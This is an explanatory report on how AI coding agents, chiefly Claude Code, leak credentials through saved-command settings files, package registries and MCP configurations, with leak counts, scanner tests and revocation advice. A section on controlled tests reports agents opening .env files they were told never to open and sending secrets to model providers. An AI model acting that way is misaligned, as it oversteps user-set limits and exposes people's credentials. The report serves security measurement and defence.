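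The filter drops some dummy credentials, and GitGuardian accepts that it will occasionally drop real ones. GitGuardian also excludes repositories with abnormally high leak rates, such as those where a program seems to be committing repeatedly. This makes sense for measuring the total, but it may remove some of the worst agent leaks, because an agent working in a loop could look the same. Nobody outside the company can check how many were removed, or whether the filter affects agents' code differently from people's.

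### How to settle the question

Much of the data for a better comparison already exists. Horikawa and colleagues' collection has 141,034 commits by Claude Code and 2.65 million commits labelled human from the same period, nearly all from repositories that also have human commits from before AI assistants. They studied authorship rather than leaks, but someone could run one secret scanner over the whole collection, then compare Claude Code's commits with human-labelled commits of similar size and file types from the same repository.

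The sample is probably large enough. Distinguishing a rate of 15 leaking commits per 1,000 from 18 takes about 28,000 commits in each group, or several times that if a few developers cause most of the leaks. The researchers would need to count both the leaking commits and the secrets in them, and check a sample of the scanner's results by hand in case it makes more mistakes with one group.

This would show whether Claude Code does worse than people in well-run projects, but not whether it does worse than a beginner would in a first project. The repositories all date from before April 2020 and have at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). The collection also covers only each project's main branch, so it would miss a secret that someone pushed to another branch and removed before merging.

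A company could run a stronger test by giving a coding agent to a randomly chosen half of its teams a few months before the rest, and scanning everything both halves commit. Random assignment would deal with differences in experience and type of project, and the company's logs would show which commits an agent had made, whether or not they were labeled. The company could also count the secrets that pre-commit hooks and push protection stopped, which never appear in public data.

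The researchers should report leaks per developer as well as per commit, since agents can increase total leaks just by helping people commit more. To determine fault, they would also have to trace whether the agent or the developer first put each secret in a file.

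## Who put the secret there: the case of Claude Code's saved commands

For one kind of leak, outsiders can partly work out who put the secret there from the traces it leaves. When a user permanently approves a command, Claude Code saves it, including any password or key it contains, in the project's local settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`. In November 2026, two security companies reported that thousands of these passwords and keys had reached GitHub.

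Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argues that people created the saved-command files by hand. GitGuardian disputes this, although it usually attributes leaks to human decisions. Apiiro reported that Claude had co-authored many of the commits involved.

### How a password ends up in the settings file

Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands. The user can allow a command once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing it in future. Some rules are patterns that cover many similar commands, and others record one exact command. According to Menow's *Claude Code*, a French article about Apiiro's study, only exact rules preserve a secret.

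Suppose the developer of the hotel site asks the agent whether a test booking reached the database. The agent writes a command that logs in with the database password, and the developer chooses "don't ask again". The settings file might then look like this, with an invented password and address:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=not-a-real-one psql -h db.example.com -U hotel -c 'SELECT * FROM bookings')"
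    ]
  }
}
```

The `npm test` rule is a pattern and contains nothing sensitive. The `psql` rule is the exact command, including the password after `PGPASSWORD=`. Claude Code can now repeat the command without asking, and anyone who opens the file can log in to the database.

iTnews reports that Apiiro got the same result with two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that the behaviour comes from Claude Code, not the model. A more careful model might put fewer passwords in its commands, but Claude Code would still save any password in a command the user approved.

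The words "don't ask again" are about permission, so a user has little reason to expect the command to be stored. A developer writing for ironPeak describes glancing at each request for half a second before allowing it, and only later noticing a committed settings file full of secrets. That developer had supplied the secrets, but in the hotel example the agent could have found the password in .env. The saved rule looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the file alone whether the developer or the agent first put the secret in the command.

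### An ignore rule that stays on one machine

Claude Code creates the file the first time a user gives a standing approval, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also stores a few preferences there, such as whether to show tips. Many copies therefore contain no secrets.

Anthropic doesn't intend anyone to commit the file. When Claude Code first writes it in a git repository, it adds the file to the user's machine-wide ignore list but not to the project's own .gitignore, so copies of the project don't include the ignore rule.

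Apiiro's report, which Cybernews quotes, describes several ways this can fail. The folder may not be a repository yet when Claude Code writes the file. This could easily happen to a beginner who builds a site with an agent and asks it to publish at the end. The developer may also copy the folder to another computer, which copies the settings file but not the ignore list.

The rule also fails if somebody has already committed the file. Each newly approved command can then go out with the next commit.

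### Apiiro's count of public copies

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. It found at least one secret in 1,122 of them (1.1 percent), and 1,379 distinct secrets in all.

More than a third of these opened a database directly, including 379 database passwords and 122 keys for the database service Supabase. There were also 43 logins for public servers, some for the root account, which controls the whole machine. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected. One had exposed the owner's password for a medical-records database.

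Apiiro then added older versions of the file, the shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. This raised the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The new total includes the earlier one.

Apiiro judged the credentials by their format and context without trying to log in with them, so some may have expired or never worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The 1.1 percent leaves out everyone whose settings file never reached public GitHub, presumably most Claude Code users, so it isn't a leak rate for Claude Code users.

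### GitGuardian's larger count, and a fall it couldn't explain

GitGuardian published its own count on 9 November. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that the count covered everything pushed in these files between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including secrets that are no longer public. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 repositories and confirmed that 5,343 of the credentials (17 percent) worked when it detected them.

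This is about 12 times Apiiro's wider total. Much of the difference may come from repositories that owners had deleted or made private before Apiiro searched, and the two companies may also define secrets differently. Even the larger number equals about 0.1 percent of the new secrets GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2025.

Monthly leaks through the settings file peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell 92 percent to 959 in October. GitGuardian said it didn't know what had changed and that the question was one for Anthropic.

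Publicity from Apiiro's study can't be the reason, because Apiiro published it in November. A fall in the use of AI tools is also unlikely, because declared AI contributions had grown quickly by July. Claude Code may have started to save fewer exact commands, or users may have switched to modes that ask for fewer approvals. GitHub may also have blocked more of the keys from being pushed.

The explanation matters for deciding who is to blame. If Anthropic cut these leaks by changing the program, while its users were no more careful than before, then the program's design had caused most of them.

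### Did people create the files by hand?

Cherny replied to Apiiro on Hacker News, a discussion forum, that Claude Code automatically ignores the file when it creates it, "so in this case the files were manually created and checked in". That doesn't follow, because a file that Claude Code created can still end up in a commit in all the ways Apiiro described, despite the ignore rule.

To test the claim, GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found that every secret was inside a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. A few people might type such rules themselves, but thousands are unlikely to have done so without a single deviation. This is strong evidence that Claude Code wrote the secrets to the files, but it doesn't show who committed them.

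Cherny could still be partly right about some files. A developer might create the settings file or copy it from another project, and Claude Code might later add approved commands to it. If Claude Code has Git ignore only the files it creates, as Cherny's wording suggests, nothing would keep that file out of a commit. The developer would have made the file, but Claude Code would have saved the password in it with an approved command.

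### What the co-author line proves

Apiiro's evidence about the commits is less direct. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets (49 percent), Claude co-authored at least one commit that changed the settings file, so it seems unlikely that people checked everything in by hand.

It doesn't follow that Claude Code chose to publish the file, or that the commit in question added the secret. Suppose a developer accidentally commits the settings file on Monday, when it contains only harmless rules. On Tuesday the developer approves a command with a password in it. On Wednesday the developer asks Claude Code to commit all the changes, and the new rule is included because git already tracks the file. The co-author line appears on Wednesday's commit, although the developer made the original mistake.

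The 49 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all commits in these repositories Claude co-authored. That share may be large, since everyone with this file has probably used Claude Code. If it is about half, the 49 percent shows only that Claude Code treats the settings file like any other file. That would still be a fault in the program, since Anthropic says nobody should commit this file.

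The other 566 repositories may also include unlabelled commits by Claude Code.

Radware's figure for AI authorship in instruction files is much lower, at 10 to 16 percent, but it isn't comparable because it covers only the commits that introduced a leaked line. Tracing each saved command to the commit that introduced it would show how often Claude Code itself committed the secret.

### Leaks that don't involve a commit

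Some of these files became public without passing through git. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, by the security company Lakera, describes an earlier search of npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers publish packages. Lakera ran the search after a developer, Kirill Efimov, noticed settings files inside published packages.

The command `npm publish` builds a package from the contents of the project folder. Developers can exclude files by listing them in `.npmignore`, or they can use the package's configuration to list the files to include. But npm doesn't exclude the `.claude` folder by default or warn the developer that it's there.

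Lakera wrote a program that followed the registry's feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and checked its contents. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the settings file. The program found credentials in 33 of these files, in 30 packages. The credentials included npm tokens, which are especially dangerous because an attacker could use one to publish a malicious version of the owner's package.

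TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls these credentials live, but Lakera doesn't report testing them.

About one in 13 of the files on npm contained credentials, compared with roughly one in 90 on GitHub. Lakera's count includes passwords for test accounts on developers' own machines, which may explain part of the gap. Publishing a package also requires logging in, so people who publish may be more likely to approve commands that contain a token. With only 33 files, the npm rate is a rough estimate.

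GitGuardian found 613 more secrets from settings files in public images on Docker Hub, a service for sharing packaged software. One token for the web company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of a single image. Pplware's *Claude Code está a expor passwords e chaves secretas no GitHub* explains that Docker copies the project folder without applying git's local ignore rules.

Cherny's account doesn't cover these cases, because nobody had to check anything in. The developers chose to publish a package or an image, but they had no obvious reason to expect it to contain a list of approved commands.

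### Who adds secrets to agents' pull requests

The best evidence that people are the main source comes from a different setting. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) studied lines added to files where mistakes have serious consequences, such as deployment settings and shell scripts. The lines came from 4,022 pull requests in AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents.

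Two AI models searched those lines for security problems. In 376 changes that people had labelled, about 91 percent of the problems the models flagged were real, and the models found about 78 percent of the real problems. The study found a problem in 38.9 percent of the pull requests, but this figure has little to do with leaked secrets, because most of the problems concerned outside software that the project didn't pin to a fixed version.

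Sakib and colleagues identified 272 apparent secrets and judged 74 of them to be genuine. People introduced 50 of these (67.6 percent) and agents introduced 24. With so few secrets, the true human share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 78 percent, which is still a majority. People also probably wrote less of the code than agents did in pull requests that agents had opened. If so, a line added by a person was much more likely to contain a secret than a line added by an agent.

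This doesn't settle the question for Claude Code on a developer's laptop. Some of the agents in the dataset, such as Copilot's, work in the cloud, away from the developer's .env file. Some commits under people's names may also be unlabelled agent work. The study attributes each secret to whoever added it, but a secret can end up in the settings file after an agent writes a command, the developer approves it and a program saves it.

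Reviewers and security tools commented on only 14 of the 74 genuine secrets. Sakib and colleagues conclude that review missed the other 60, or 81.1 percent. But a chart on their poster labels those 60 as "silently removed", so someone may have noticed a few and removed them without comment.

### Controlled tests of agents

A controlled test can avoid the question of who put a secret there by planting one and watching what the agent does with it. Roleke (2025), in *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, placed realistic fake secrets in six open-source projects and gave Codex and Claude Code several tasks. A program recorded every message the agents sent to the companies that run their models.

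When asked to help set up a project, every agent sent at least one secret to the model provider from every project, on every run. This is unsurprising, because setting up a project usually means reading its configuration. When asked to add a small feature, the agents sent fewer secrets but still sent some.

Instructions to protect secrets didn't reliably work. Claude sent more secrets when the prompt asked for help with the setup "without leaking any secrets" than when the prompt didn't mention secrets. Agents told never to open the .env or .yml files sometimes opened them partway through the task.

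Roleke sells a product that intercepts secrets on their way to model providers, and the models tested date from 2025. The test also counts a secret as leaked once the provider receives it, whether or not the agent writes it to a file. Still, the test shows that agents pick up secrets the developer never mentioned, so a password in a saved command could have come from something the agent read.

*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* tested five older models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 93 software setup tasks. The agents took at least one insecure action in 21 percent of their runs. That figure covers many kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show how often agents write keys into code.

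A direct test would need only a small change to Roleke's design. Researchers could put a unique fake key in .env, give the agent a task that fails without it, and then search for the key in the finished commits and the settings file. Any copy outside .env would have come from the agent or its program, because nobody else would have touched the project.

### What Anthropic has offered to change

Users had been reporting the problem on GitHub since August 2025, more than a year before Apiiro's study. Cherny wrote that Claude Code had historically left secrets in what it saves because many good tools remove them, but that the team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. The team planned to prototype basic secret scanning and make auto mode catch commands that contain secrets, though Cherny acknowledged that this might not solve the problem.

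Cherny also advised developers to use auto mode, so that they don't have to keep lists of allowed commands. A reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen in auto mode, and Cherny agreed.

GitLab's guide, published after Apiiro's study, calls a line in the project's .gitignore the simplest fix and notes that Claude Code still doesn't add one. That line would have prevented many of the leaks on GitHub, but malware could still read the passwords stored in plain text on the developer's own machine.

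Apiiro advises users to approve patterns instead of exact commands. This keeps passwords out of the file but gives the agent more freedom. A pattern that covers every `psql` command would let the agent delete the hotel's bookings without asking.

Keeping the password out of the command is safer. If the command refers to an environment variable such as `$DB_PASSWORD`, the saved rule contains only the variable's name, so the file doesn't expose the password, no matter who commits it. Anthropic could try to make Claude Code write its commands this way by default, though Roleke's results are a reason not to rely on instructions alone.

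Removing secrets before saving a rule would work even when the agent or user has typed a password in full, but only if Claude Code can recognise the password. A password after `PGPASSWORD=` may be an ordinary word. Two popular scanners both missed the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files that Apiiro found.

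## How many of these secrets can a scanner recognise?

Apiiro ran two popular scanners over the 1,122 public settings files in which it had found a secret. According to iTnews, Gitleaks flagged 564 of them (50 percent) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57 percent). Together they flagged 907 files (81 percent).

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both scanners flagged the file | 300 | 26.7% |
| Only Gitleaks flagged it | 264 | 23.5% |
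| Only TruffleHog flagged it | 343 | 30.6% |
| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19.2% |

Using both scanners cut the number of missed files by more than half compared with using either one alone, because they often missed different files. Both missed 215 files, close to the roughly 238 expected if each had missed files independently of the other.

The scanners may have found a smaller share of the secrets than of the files, because a single match flags a file even if it contains several secrets. Apiiro also chose files in which it had already found secrets, so the test leaves out any it missed. But Apiiro didn't try to log in with the credentials, so some may have been dummies that a scanner was right to ignore.

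### Why a password in a command looks like ordinary text

Source code usually gives a scanner some help. In `db_password = "BlueKettle9"`, the variable's name identifies the string as a password, and the quotation marks show where it starts and ends. In a saved command, the same password might look like this:

```
mysql -u hotel -pBlueKettle9 bookings
```

The only clue is `-p`, which MySQL's command-line program uses to mark a password. Other commands use `-p` differently, such as `mkdir -p images`, which creates a folder. A rule that flagged whatever came after `-p` would raise constant false alarms.

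Apiiro gives the same explanation in its report, which Cybernews quotes. Scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". One of Apiiro's examples, `PGPASSWORD=`, contains the word "password", but a scanner that checks for randomness would still dismiss a short password such as BlueKettle9.

A scanner that searches every file can find a recognisable key in an AI tool's settings file. Being in that file, as part of approved commands, therefore can't be the main reason scanners miss these secrets, although TechTalks quotes Check Point, the company that owns Lakera, giving this as a different explanation. GitLab recommends its own push check for catching secrets in these files, because it examines the contents of a push whatever the files are called.

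Searching more broadly would catch more passwords, but it would raise far too many false alarms for a check that blocks pushes. Chen and colleagues began their study of agent skills with a keyword search that covered known prefixes, words such as "token", and the usual ways for a program to read its settings. The search flagged 8,679 of the 17,022 skills. Further analysis, sandbox tests and a manual review found hardcoded credentials in only 107 of those, or about one in 80.

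### Hardcoded credentials in MCP configuration files

Secrets in MCP configuration files should be easier to find than secrets in commands, because each one is in a named field. In September 2026 the security company Hush Security published a study of about 82,000 of these files. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes the study's method.

The researchers searched public GitHub for the filenames that major coding agents use. In each file they recorded the contents of the slots where a credential could go, such as environment settings and login headers. A slot might hold a hardcoded value, a reference to an environment variable or a secrets manager, an instruction to ask the user, a placeholder, or nothing.

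Hush found a hardcoded credential in 12 percent of the slots. This isn't the share of files with a leak, since one file can have many slots. Of the hardcoded credentials, 55 percent had no format that would identify a provider. Most of these (31 percent of all hardcoded credentials) were tokens for internal MCP servers, which companies run for their own staff.

Hush looked for credentials without a known format by checking the name of the setting and the value's length, randomness and mix of characters. It reports that very few of the values found this way were harmless identifiers. But short, word-like passwords tend to fail these tests, so the true share of credentials without a provider's format is probably above 55 percent.

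Hush didn't test whether the credentials worked. It treats its counts as lower bounds, because GitHub's search covers only each project's default branch, leaves out forks and limits the results for each query. The researchers also checked up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 files with credentials. In 243 of the files, someone had removed a secret that remained in the history, where a scan of only the current files would miss it.

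Hush's chief executive, Micha Rave, argues that scanning and blocking aren't nearly enough because the riskiest credentials in these files match no known pattern. Scanning only for providers' formats would miss more than half of what Hush found, which supports his argument. But Hush found those credentials by scanning too, so the argument is weaker against scanning in general. A scanner that knows how MCP files are laid out can flag any literal value in a credential slot, even if the value looks like an ordinary word.

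### Specific and generic secrets across public GitHub

Across public commits as a whole, GitGuardian classed 55.4 percent of the secrets it found in 2025 as specific, up from 46.3 percent in 2024, and the rest as generic. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hush's, because GitGuardian counts some database connection strings as specific, while Hush put many database passwords in its group of secrets without a provider's format.

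The number of generic secrets still grew, from about 11.5 million in 2024 to 12.8 million in 2025, based on GitGuardian's percentages and totals. Specific secrets grew much faster, from about 9.9 million to 15.9 million. GitGuardian attributes the shift towards specific secrets partly to programs using more outside services, and partly to its new detectors, which now recognise some secrets it would previously have called generic.

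A generic secret such as a database password can do as much damage as an API key. GitGuardian's classifier linked 29 percent of generic secrets to data storage, the largest category it could identify. GitGuardian also links 35 percent of the incidents it rates as critical to generic secrets, though this figure needs some caution because the company does the rating and sells detection of generic secrets.

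The generic share was higher on company systems that GitGuardian found exposed on the internet by mistake. Of 57,000 secrets on self-hosted GitLab servers, 65 percent were generic. A likely reason is that companies' private code connects to more of their own databases and internal services. Those servers also lack GitHub's push protection, but that would lower the generic share, because more specific secrets would get through.

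Even specific secrets can get through if the provider is new. Someone has to learn what the provider's keys look like, write a pattern and check that it raises few false alarms before a code host can safely use it to block pushes. GitGuardian's example of this lag is the 113,000 leaked DeepSeek keys, which made up about 9 percent of the AI service secrets it found in 2025.

GitGuardian must have had a detector for those keys, because it counted them. The delay was in GitHub's push protection. Keys that no scanner recognises yet may not appear in any count, so the published figures probably understate leaks of new providers' keys.

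### Why public leaks can't show what push protection stops

Public repositories contain only the secrets that GitHub didn't block or that somebody pushed despite a block. For this reason, nobody can work out from public counts what share of agents' leaks push protection stops. Consider two invented cases:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets that agents tried to push | 100 | 50 |
| Secrets that push protection blocked | 50 | 0 |
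| Specific secrets that became public | 10 | 10 |
| Generic secrets that became public | 40 | 40 |
| Share that push protection stopped | 50% | 0% |

In case A, agents tried to push more specific secrets than generic ones. But a researcher who scanned public GitHub would see the same 50 secrets in both cases and might conclude that agents mostly leak passwords.

Apiiro's count may have this problem. Apiiro found 379 database passwords in Claude Code's settings files, but only 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Users may rarely approve commands that contain such keys, or they may do so often and GitHub blocks most of the files before they become public. GitGuardian says the number of secrets per repository in its own data has stayed stable partly because push protection catches some of the most common credentials.

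GitHub has most of the data to answer this question. It could take all pushes that include a commit marked as an agent's and count the secrets it blocked, those that users pushed anyway and those it detected only afterwards. It would have to count each secret once, since an agent may retry a blocked push several times. The count would miss agent commits that aren't marked.

GitHub would also need to estimate how many secrets its scanner never recognised, which would require people to read a random sample of the accepted pushes. At GitGuardian's rate of about 15 secrets per 1,000 commits, a sample of 10,000 commits would contain around 150 secrets, enough for a rough estimate.

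*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) is a good example of how to build the list. It looked for secrets in the JavaScript code that 113 enterprise web applications send to users' browsers. An AI model was given the code and a strict definition of a secret, but none of the scanner's rules or results. People reviewed the model's findings, and an analyst added secrets it had missed. The final list had 194 credentials. It left out identifiers that companies publish on purpose, so a scanner isn't penalised for correctly ignoring them. The method can't find a secret that both the model and the analyst overlooked, but it avoids testing a scanner only on secrets it can already detect.

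### Testing scanners on known secrets

Researchers can also avoid the selection problem by testing scanners on a known set of secrets. Basak and colleagues compared scanners in 2023, before developers had MCP configurations or Claude Code settings files to leak. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) provides a newer test on secrets with known formats.

Mishra generated 400 keys, 40 for each of ten types, and mixed them with 700 harmless strings and lines of code. Gitleaks found 80 percent of the keys when the fake login tokens were filled with random characters, which it correctly rejects, and 90 percent when the tokens had a realistic internal structure. TruffleHog, with its live testing of keys turned off, found 60 percent in both cases. Neither scanner raised a false alarm.

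Mishra's own scanner found all 400 keys but raised 17 false alarms. Mishra declines to rank the three scanners because each found either every key of a given type or none. The test therefore amounts to ten observations per scanner, too few to show a reliable difference.

Detection depended heavily on the text around a key. TruffleHog found none of the Amazon keys when they appeared alone and all of them when the matching secret key was in the same file. Gitleaks missed six of the nine types it normally detects when the key was a bare value inside brackets, as in `f(KEY)`. Its rules for those types accept a key only if certain characters follow it, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon, but not a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand.

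Keys inside brackets are usually in quotation marks, so that case may be uncommon in working code. Keys in web addresses are a more realistic problem. In `?key=SECRET&next=1`, an ampersand follows the key, so Gitleaks would miss the key if it belonged to one of the six types.

The same rule may affect Claude Code's saved commands. The settings file is in JSON, a text format that requires a backslash before a double quotation mark inside a string. If a saved command contains a key in double quotation marks, the key is therefore followed by a backslash, which isn't on the list of characters Mishra found in Gitleaks' rules. Mishra didn't test this case, but Gitleaks would probably miss a key for the payment company Stripe there. If Apiiro used a version with the same rules, this could explain some of the 558 files that Gitleaks missed.

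None of this covers passwords. The best measurements for passwords use CredData, a collection of labelled secrets and harmless strings from real repositories. Rice tested Betterleaks on it and published the results on the lookingatcomputer blog.

| Betterleaks on CredData | Precision | Recall | Secrets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the randomness (entropy) filter | 89% | 69% | 3,876 of 12,374 |
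| With the new filter, plus a low randomness threshold | 91% | 87% | 1,578 of 12,374 |

The launch post for Betterleaks, published by the security company Aikido, gives a much higher recall of 98.6 percent. That figure covers only the new filter, tested on strings that someone had already picked out as possible secrets. Secrets that the scanner's patterns miss never reach the filter, so 87 percent is the better guide to what a user would get.

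Even 87 percent may be too high. Rice adjusted some rules while testing on the same data, though without writing any for particular secrets, and had Claude write a new scoring script because the original wouldn't run. Rice also thinks some of the dataset's labels are wrong. CredData consists of ordinary repository files. In Apiiro's test on saved commands, Gitleaks flagged only half of the files.

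### Detection by language models

A language model can use the meaning of the surrounding text, so it might identify the word after `mysql -p` as a password. Most published results, though, are for models that check strings a pattern has already matched.

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports one of the best scores, from a fairly small model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, trained to separate real secrets from false alarms. On 3,000 strings, the model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.985 out of 1. But all the strings had already matched patterns, so the test didn't include any secret that the patterns missed.

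Half of the strings were real secrets, which also makes the task easier than everyday scanning. Suppose a model catches 98.5 percent of real secrets and wrongly flags 1.5 percent of harmless strings. If half the strings are real secrets, its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 98.5 percent. If only one string in 20 is real, the same model correctly flags about 493 out of 10,000 strings and wrongly flags about 143, so its precision drops to 78 percent.

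GitHub's new model for blocking passwords similarly scores only the strings that pattern matching passes to it. The patterns can be looser because the model can remove the extra false alarms, but it can't recover a password that the patterns skipped.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in August 2026, reads the whole text and marks personal information and secrets, including passwords and API keys, without needing patterns written in advance. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop, so a developer could use it without sending code to another company. Users can also adjust it to catch more secrets, but it then raises more false alarms.

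It has much the same known weaknesses as other scanners. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can miss new credential formats, tokens specific to one project and secrets split up by the surrounding code. It can also flag harmless checksums and sample keys. A model that reads context should do better on a password in a command, but nobody has published a test of one on Claude Code's saved commands.

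Rice calls using a large language model as the whole scanner lazy, expensive and slow, but approves of using one to check a scanner's results. Privacy Filter is small, so much of the objection about cost and speed doesn't apply to it.

### Making secrets easier to recognise

Providers can make their keys easier for a scanner to recognise by starting them with a distinctive prefix, which lets a host block them with few false alarms.

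A company can do the same for its own tokens by having its internal MCP server issue them with a prefix such as "hotelmcp_" and adding a custom pattern for that prefix to push protection. In Hush's data, tokens for internal servers made up 31 percentage points of the 55 percent with no provider's format. If every company took this step, the unrecognisable share would fall to about 24 percent. The pattern would protect only repositories where the company had set it up, so it wouldn't cover an employee's personal account.

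Prefixes don't help with passwords that people choose. Connection strings have a recognisable shape, because the username and password come before the address of the database. But manuals contain many sample connection strings. Mishra built a scanner and tested it on 292,527 lines of open-source code. Six of its ten false alarms were copies of a template for connecting to Redis, a database.

Blocking a file by name doesn't require recognising the secrets inside it. GitLab's rule against Claude Code's settings file would have stopped all 1,122 files in Apiiro's test, including the 215 that both scanners missed, if their owners had used it from the start. The rule's precision would be very low, since only about one in 93 public copies of the file contained a secret. This hardly matters, because even a harmless copy doesn't belong in a shared repository, and a developer whose push fails only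 has to remove the file.

Developers can't treat MCP configuration files this way, because teams share them so that everyone connects to the same tools. A rule that allows only references and placeholders in the files' credential slots would keep secrets out of those slots without having to recognise them. Ordinary source code and instruction files allow any text, so a scanner still has to work out from context that a short password there is a secret.

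## Revoking leaked secrets, and giving agents credentials that expire

Scanners and file rules will miss some secrets, and once a secret is in a public repository, its owner can't find out who has copied it. Many security researchers therefore argue that the owner should treat it as stolen, and that revoking it is the only fix. The owner's programs usually still need a credential, so the owner normally replaces the revoked one, a process developers call rotation.

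Truffle Security's *A developer exposes an AWS key in a public git repository* recommends rotating a leaked key to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, because deleting the key from the code or the git history doesn't stop it from working.

Deleting a leaked secret in a second commit does little to hide it from an AI agent. In a test described in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can* (2026), GitGuardian researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and set an AI agent on it using ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing. Some prompts asked only for a general security assessment, but the agent found eight of the nine in every run where it investigated, using the same git commands that developers use. The eight included an AWS key that the next commit had removed.

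Developers often remove a leaked secret without revoking it. After Chen and colleagues told the owners of agent skills about hardcoded credentials, owners removed them from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. Flare's *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* reports that developers often deleted secrets from their published software images, but 75 percent didn't revoke or rotate them.

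### The order of work

Suppose the developer of the invented hotel site discovers that the .env file is public. For the payment key, the usual order of work is:

1. Create a new key at the payment service.
2. Put the new key everywhere the old one was in use, and check that payments still go through.
3. Revoke the old key.
4. Check the service's logs for anything a stranger did while the old key worked.
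5. Clean the git history, if it still seems worth the trouble.

Creating the replacement first keeps the site running but leaves the leaked key working until the third step. GitGuardian advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before rotating it, to avoid an outage. Truffle Security instead tells developers to invalidate the key immediately, because automated scanners find keys on GitHub within about five minutes.

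The better advice depends on how much harm an outage would do. A small hotel can probably manage without online payments for ten minutes, so its developer should revoke the key first. A large shop that runs dozens of programs on one key might lose more from an outage than from a short delay in revoking the key.

A database user typically has only one password, so setting a new password immediately disables the old one, and any program still using the old one stops working. To avoid the interruption, the developer can create a second database user, switch the site to it and then delete the first.

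The logs matter because an intruder may have created another way in. GitGuardian recommends looking for new keys, accounts and permissions, which revoking the original key would not remove.

Cleaning the commit history comes last because it doesn't revoke the leaked key. Until the developer finishes the other steps, the old commit is also a useful record of which secrets leaked and when.

### Issuers that revoke leaked tokens themselves

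Some leaked credentials stop working without any action by the owner. GitHub runs a partner program for companies that issue tokens. When it recognises a partner's token in public code, it reports the token to that company, which decides what to do. Truffle Security points out that GitHub doesn't require partners to revoke anything.

The registries where programmers publish packages revoke leaked tokens. npm's *Protecting Package Publishers* explains that npm checks each reported token, revokes it if it works and emails the package's maintainer. PyPI, the Python registry, also revokes reported tokens, often within seconds (PyPI, 2023). If a GitHub username and password appear in a public repository, GitHub resets the password and emails the owner, according to its *Secret scanning detects and revokes leaked passwords* (2022).

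The cloud providers are less consistent. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of API keys on public websites, reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure disable exposed keys, notify the owner or do both. The study doesn't separate the two responses. AWS attaches a "quarantine" policy that blocks some actions attackers commonly take, then contacts the owner by email, through a support case and on the account's dashboard. AWS says this protects the account without disabling the key entirely, because disabling it could disrupt the customer's own systems.

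Truffle Security's July 2026 tests of credentials from its archive of public code show how much these policies matter. Most of the survival figures below come from Linuxiac's *Over Half a Million Credentials Leaked on GitHub Remain Active* (2026), and the Google Cloud figure comes from Хакер's Russian article *Репозитории на GitHub раскрывают более 543 000 учетных данных* (2026). The AWS figure comes from a separate Truffle Security study, reported in eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026).

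| Credential | Response to a public leak | Still working when tested |
|---|---|---|
| npm token | npm revokes it | 1 of 101,886 |
| Hugging Face token | Probably revoked, given how few survive | 15 of 30,437 (0.05%) |
| GitHub token | GitHub revokes it | 260 of 73,048 (0.4%) |
| Google Cloud service account key | Google disables it, notifies the owner or both | 69,041 of 126,963 (54%) |
| MySQL connection string | No central issuer | 1,806 of 2,421 (75%) |
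| AWS key | AWS restricts it and notifies the owner | 9,308 of 10,616 (88%) |
| PostgreSQL connection string | No central issuer | 11,465 of 12,985 (88%) |

The table probably exaggerates the contrast. GitHub, which owns npm, retired every npm token of an older type in December 2025, whether or not it had leaked, and this must account for some of npm's near-perfect result. The database totals probably include only databases that the researchers could reach. Leaving out databases that their owners had shut down would make the survival rate look higher. Still, these problems can't fully explain differences this large.

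Automatic revocation also depends on the host recognising the token. In November 2025 the Shai-Hulud 2 malware stole npm tokens from developers' machines and exposed them. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that more than 60 percent of the tokens still worked on 1 December. The malware may have published the tokens in a form that GitHub's scanner didn't recognise.

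Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to have been revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket. GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* describes a similar system that forwards tokens to their issuers, but a project needs GitLab's secret detection to use it, and it isn't available on the free tier. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* reports that when a blogger leaked an AWS key on GitLab with the paid tier switched on, AWS attached its quarantine policy 22 seconds after publication and sent an email five seconds later.

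#### Quarantined keys still work

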